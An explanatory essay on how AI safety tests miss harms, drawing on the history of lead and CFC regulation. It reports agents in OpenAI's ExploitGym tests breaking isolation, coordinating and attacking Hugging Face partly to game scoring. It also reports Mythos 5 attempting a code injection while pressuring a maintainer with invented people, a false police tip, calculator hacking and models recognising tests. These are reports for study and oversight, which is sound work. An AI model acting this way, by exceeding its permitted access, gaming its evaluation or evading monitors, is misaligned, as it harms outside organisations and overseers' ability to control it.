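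OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Many of these tests resemble acute toxicity studies, because they judge whether an answer is acceptable and do not measure what months of use do to a person. Someone could become dependent on a chatbot without getting an answer that a grader would reject. OpenAI has partly addressed this by adding a set of long conversations to its tests. It has since said that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

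### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The models ran as AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, and were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

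Many of the agents were stuck on exercises that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but kept going because they thought the scoring program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

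Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after one of its security alerts. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

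OpenAI had partly assessed the test itself as a source of harm, since it had isolated the agents and checked the barriers around them. But it had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. It also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the system did not cover the ExploitGym tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

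OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models it had rated Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* stated that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including development. This wording allowed a risk assessment of each test but did not clearly require one.

OpenAI ran the tests to find out how dangerous its models were, so it had to choose precautions before it knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

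This was mainly a channel that developers had named but not measured, since cyberattacks and loss of human control were already on their lists of hazards. The cooperation among agents in separate tests comes closer to a channel that no one had imagined. But OpenAI staff had seen an early form of it in May, and by July the company had not followed up on that warning.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a similar incident that it had not studied would be a much better test.

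METR's report is a useful but partial check on OpenAI's account. Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company and did not examine the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and described those agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

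### Other evaluation incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the testing company Irregular linked breaches involving models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a single issue. Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they informed the public separately, with Google last. One contractor's mistake can affect the tests of every developer that uses it, so four clean results from the same contractor would be weaker evidence than four from independent contractors.

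Government testers have had the same problem. In July the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. After failing, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual safeguards were off.

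A model can also cause trouble without hacking skill. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam. A threshold for cyberattack ability would not have detected this risk, because filling in a form is an ordinary task.

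Incidents continued after OpenAI and METR published their reports in August. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether models behave as their developers intend. The evaluation involved the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data.

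OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power those models need. OpenAI has also asked California to legally require monitoring during training and evaluation.

### Models that recognise a test

Early lead studies missed much of the harm because their control groups had also been exposed to lead. AI tests could also miss harm if models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

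Models can often recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2 judged whether records came from tests or from ordinary use. It labelled traditional test sets as tests almost 100 percent of the time, but labelled only 5.4 percent of real traffic that way. These figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed when it recognised a test.

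Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 real conversations and another in 100, but both recognise tests and misbehave in only 1 of every 1,000 test conversations. An evaluator would conclude that the models were equally safe.

OpenAI's researchers tried to keep models from recognising tests by using real conversations. They removed an older model's last answer, had a new model write a replacement, and checked the replacement for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests 5.1 percent of the time, about as often as it did real ones.

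The method could have revealed an unexpected problem with GPT-5.1 before its release, although the researchers ran this simulation only afterwards. The model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they found in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. It is probably the closest of these cases to an unimagined channel, although the harm was slight.

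Forecasting how often a known problem will occur is harder. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, across the models they studied, where the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests did so in 7. But over all 20 kinds, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. For calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

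The method cannot reliably measure problems that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, a problem at that rate would occur 2,500 times a week. The method also examines one answer at a time, so it would not show whether someone was slowly becoming dependent.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The UK institute found that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, which seemed to justify the attack. The model continued the attack even after repeatedly receiving information that the people involved were real and had nothing to do with the test. A mistaken belief about the test may therefore have contributed to the attack, but cannot fully explain it.

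### Test questions in training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include published test questions and answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has memorised the answers to 40 of them. If it can solve half of the other 60, it will score 70 percent, although its real ability is closer to 50 percent. If two models have memorised the same answers, their scores will also be closer together than their real abilities are.

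Memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous skills, which may lead to unnecessary caution, but they can also make it look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. The lead in control groups tended to skew results in one direction, making leaded gasoline look less harmful than it was.

Published tests can cause a similar problem even if they are not in the training data. After the ExploitGym agents got onto the internet, some used the benchmark's paper and code to work out the expected answers. A developer that counted only correct answers would have overestimated the agents' skill at the exercises, though not necessarily their ability to attack real systems.

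### Where the comparison with lead holds

AI developers can check their tests against real behaviour much sooner than researchers studying lead pollution could, because those researchers had to infer natural lead levels from rocks and ancient bones. OpenAI can compare its forecast of a model's behaviour with what the model does once people start using it. Outside researchers have a harder time because they lack access to users' conversations with the model. When OpenAI's team tried its forecasting method on a public collection of 100,000 conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used the company's own recent data.

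A model that recognises a test also differs from a contaminated control animal because the test itself may change the model's behaviour, whereas the lead was in the animal whether or not anyone measured it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, while Kehoe needed a comparison group with less lead.

Comparing each new model with the one before it may be the closest parallel to using a false reference level. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that it considered more balanced, although its staff had already worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o. Comparing the two versions could show that the update was worse, but not whether the earlier version was acceptable. If each new model flattered users only slightly more than the last, every comparison could look reassuring while the total increase became large. OpenAI's newer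 mental health tests partly avoid this problem by judging answers against a written standard, which works as long as the company does not relax the standard to match its models.

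## AI safeguards that do not depend on a list of hazards

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after users complained about it, but those tests won't detect the next harm that nobody has thought to measure. Chemical regulators have tried to deal with the same problem by screening substances for quantity and persistence, and atmospheric chemists have tried to do so by monitoring what builds up in the air. AI has a rough counterpart to each approach.

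### Computing power as a measure of quantity

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training text well. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the arithmetic this takes as:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

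Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but not the American ones.

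A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and nobody has to predict what harm the model might do. But the threshold mostly determines which models get extra scrutiny. That scrutiny still relies heavily on lists of hazards, as it does under Europe's tonnage rules for chemicals.

Computing power is also a poorer measure of exposure than tonnage, because the amount used to make a model is the same whether ten people use it or 500 million. The EU law partly makes up for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. One of the criteria is how many people and businesses use the model.

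More efficient training weakens the threshold over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, roughly the rate that researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model that needed 10²⁵ training operations in 2023 would need only about 4.4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's ability without adding much to its training total by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a model work longer on each question.

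Meanwhile, developers keep using more computing power, so the limit also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on their companies. A higher limit would spare ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones. By law, the Commission must update the limit when better methods make this necessary, but in April it had not committed to doing so.

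### Releases that nobody can recall

Whether anyone can recall a model depends mainly on who has its weights. Users of a hosted model send text to the company's servers and never receive the weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

| Who has the weights | Can the developer withdraw the model? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Yes, in about a day for the flattering version of GPT-4o | Text, software and smaller models that people made with it |
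| Anyone who downloads them | No, only stop offering its own downloads | Every copy, including any with the safeguards removed |
| Thieves | No | Copies that the developer may never find |

The stock of a chemical is its emissions multiplied by its lifetime. A model file does not break down, and users can copy it, so the number of copies can keep growing after the developer stops distributing it.

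This comparison overstates the danger in one respect. A CFC-12 molecule released in 1975 can destroy as much ozone as a new one, but an open model from 2023 adds little to what people can do with newer models. An open model's persistence matters most when it is much more capable than anything else people can freely download.

A persistence rule for AI might require developers to host a very capable model for a year before publishing its weights. Developers would not need to identify a harm in advance, and they could still withdraw the model if one appeared during that year. However, researchers would have to wait a year for open weights, which let them study and retrain a model without the developer's permission. The rule would also do little about harms that take more than a year to appear.

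### Dangers before public release

METR argued in January 2025 that even a test just before release can be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares AI with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can harm the public before it has any customers:

- Someone can steal the weights, and a test of the model's behaviour does little to prevent that.
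- Employees can misuse a model inside the company.
- AI agents can pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or internal use.

The last two risks end when a company stops using the model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore recommended testing models before widespread internal use, forecasting their abilities before training, securing the weights and monitoring internal use. It also wanted companies to disclose dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release necessary.

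The Hugging Face attack 18 months later supports the argument, because it came from OpenAI's own tests and involved no customers. Before the attack, METR had tried assessing whole companies periodically, rather than one model at its release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned AI. Even these assessments can go out of date quickly, as the first ended four months before the attack.

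Theft, misuse and misaligned agents are all named hazards, so earlier testing would mainly help with dangers that developers have already thought of.

### Grouping conversations without preset labels

AI companies have records of how millions of people use their models, but there are too many for anyone to read, and they often contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns in these records.

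For each conversation, Clio has a language model answer a question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that are similar for similar answers, then uses the numbers to group the answers. A model names and describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts can browse the remaining groups without having to choose categories in advance.

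In a random sample of one million conversations, Clio found thousands of groups of conversations. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10 percent of the sample. Other groups covered dream interpretation, running fantasy role-playing games and modelling traffic flow. Clio can also reveal coordinated abuse that is not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and banned the network.

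The researchers tested the groupings on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a run on a million would cost about $490. By comparison, one rat study of brain development costs $1 million or more.

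Clio's privacy rules can hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from such systems, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would discard. If a harm appeared in one conversation in 50,000, a sample of a million would contain 20 cases, and with that threshold Clio would delete the group. A sample of five million would contain 100 cases, enough to pass the threshold, and would cost about 2,400 dollars.

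Clio needs no preset answers, but analysts still have to choose a question, much as a toxicologist chooses an endpoint, and that choice also limits what they can find. If Clio sorts conversations by task, one in which Claude flatters someone's bad essay will probably end up with other conversations about essays. Because Clio sorts each conversation separately, it would have difficulty showing a person slowly becoming dependent over months. The published analysis left out business customers, many of whom use models in ways that ordinary users do not.

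### Incident reports and automated audits

Incident reports can reveal harms that appear outside conversations. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's narrow definition of a reportable incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have counted. Near misses matter too, because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet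 assessed that count.

Developers also use AI to search for unexpected behaviour before release. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model judges the result. The auditor can change its approach as the conversation develops, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

The model under test may notice that the situation is fake. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which 95 percent of Petri's transcripts seemed less realistic than matching records of real use. The researchers made audits more realistic by having the auditor criticise and revise its work, and by giving the tested model the same instructions and tools as a real coding product. The revised audits provoked less worrying behaviour than ordinary audits that used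 as much computing power. Some of the earlier misbehaviour may have been a reaction to strange situations, or the realistic auditor may simply have pushed less hard, and these results cannot show which.

Nobody can validate a test against a harm that is still unknown, but AI researchers can partly work around this problem. In *AuditBench* (2026), they train models to have hidden faults and test whether auditors who know nothing about the faults can find them. The proportion found measures how well an open-ended search works, but only for faults that somebody could imagine and plant.

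### Outside researchers

James Lovelock could measure CFCs without a manufacturer's permission because anyone could sample the air. Records of conversations belong to AI companies, which have commercial and privacy reasons not to share them. Outsiders can study public collections of conversations, but these differ from each other and from ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image prompts, and that users in LMSYS-1M-Chat more often tested what the models could or would do.

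In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what their employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms, including those for SecureBio, which studies biological risks. In November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

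| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessment by six staff | No customer data or details of model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control; six people for four months | Staff interviews mostly limited to pre-approved employees |
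| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those of the Bureau of Mines in 1924, when the Ethyl corporation could approve the bureau's manuscripts. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. SecureBio's terms are closer to the bureau's, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights. Another evaluator, Accenture, is a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had publicly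 opposed such ties.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor.

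Two of the assignments could still reveal problems that OpenAI's existing tests do not cover. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to review how well the tests capture behaviour such as manipulation. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it did not examine.

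Most of these evaluators are AI safety specialists who worry about much the same dangers as the companies do. The geochemist and the atmospheric chemists who found the harms of lead and CFCs came from other fields. An epidemiologist with safe access to usage records might notice something that an expert on deceptive models would miss.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

CFCs and leaded gasoline are famous because they did so much harm. More than 80,000 chemicals were in use by the early 2000s, and anyone looking for a warning can pick the two worst. If ten of those chemicals caused unexpected harm on a similar scale, a regulator who assumed that every new chemical would do the same would be wrong 7,999 times out of 8,000.

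Defenders of hazard-neutral rules can reply that few chemicals are persistent, widely released and made in bulk. If 100 of the 80,000 fit that description and caused five of the ten surprises, the rate among them would be one in 20, compared with about one in 16,000 among the rest. These numbers are invented, but a real comparison would need the same counts. Frontier AI models are also few, and some reach hundreds of millions of people, so the average chemical may be a poor guide to them. And many chemicals have never been studied thoroughly, so some surprises may still be undiscovered.

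Historians could estimate how often early tests missed harms by listing every synthetic chemical produced above a certain tonnage in 1950, following them all to the present and counting the harms the tests missed. Researchers could do the same with every major AI release over several years. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 cannot supply a rate because, like the cases of chlorofluorocarbons and leaded gasoline, they attracted attention because something went wrong. Even if 30 releases in a row produced no unexpected harm, the rate could still be up to 10 percent by the rule of three, and a short follow-up would miss slow harms.

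### When to stop being cautious

Any new product might do some unknown harm, so a rule against unknown harms could justify delaying every new product. No test could end the delay, because nobody has said what to test for.

One answer is to tie caution to measurable properties and set a time limit. For example, a developer could host a model for a year before releasing it openly, and the restriction would end after that year even if some people still had concerns. The length is arbitrary, but so is that of the 90-day animal study, which regulators find useful. Analysing a million conversations, which costs about 490 dollars, also needs much less justification than keeping a useful model off the market.

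If developers assess dozens of models above the European threshold and find few problems beyond their usual lists of hazards, the case for covering so many models will be weaker. That result would be informative only if the developers had searched beyond those lists and someone had also examined a sample of models below the threshold.

### Harm before detection

Monitoring cannot prevent the first injuries. The number of people harmed before a product is withdrawn is roughly:

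people harmed ≈ users × weekly risk × (weeks to detect + weeks to withdraw)

If a hosted model has 500 million users and harms one in 10,000 of them each week, a company that takes four weeks to notice and one more to act will have harmed about 250,000 people. If the company took 40 weeks to notice, the total would be about 2 million. A company may never be able to fully withdraw an open-weight model. This calculation does not help with a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, so testing for known extreme dangers remains necessary.

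For gradual harms, monitoring is still better than waiting for doctors or journalists to notice. Researchers can measure how often it works, which determines how much better it is. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and that two people from METR and Redwood Research took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Companies could go further by planting harmless but unusual behaviour in live products without telling the monitoring team, then publishing how much of it the team found and how long that took.
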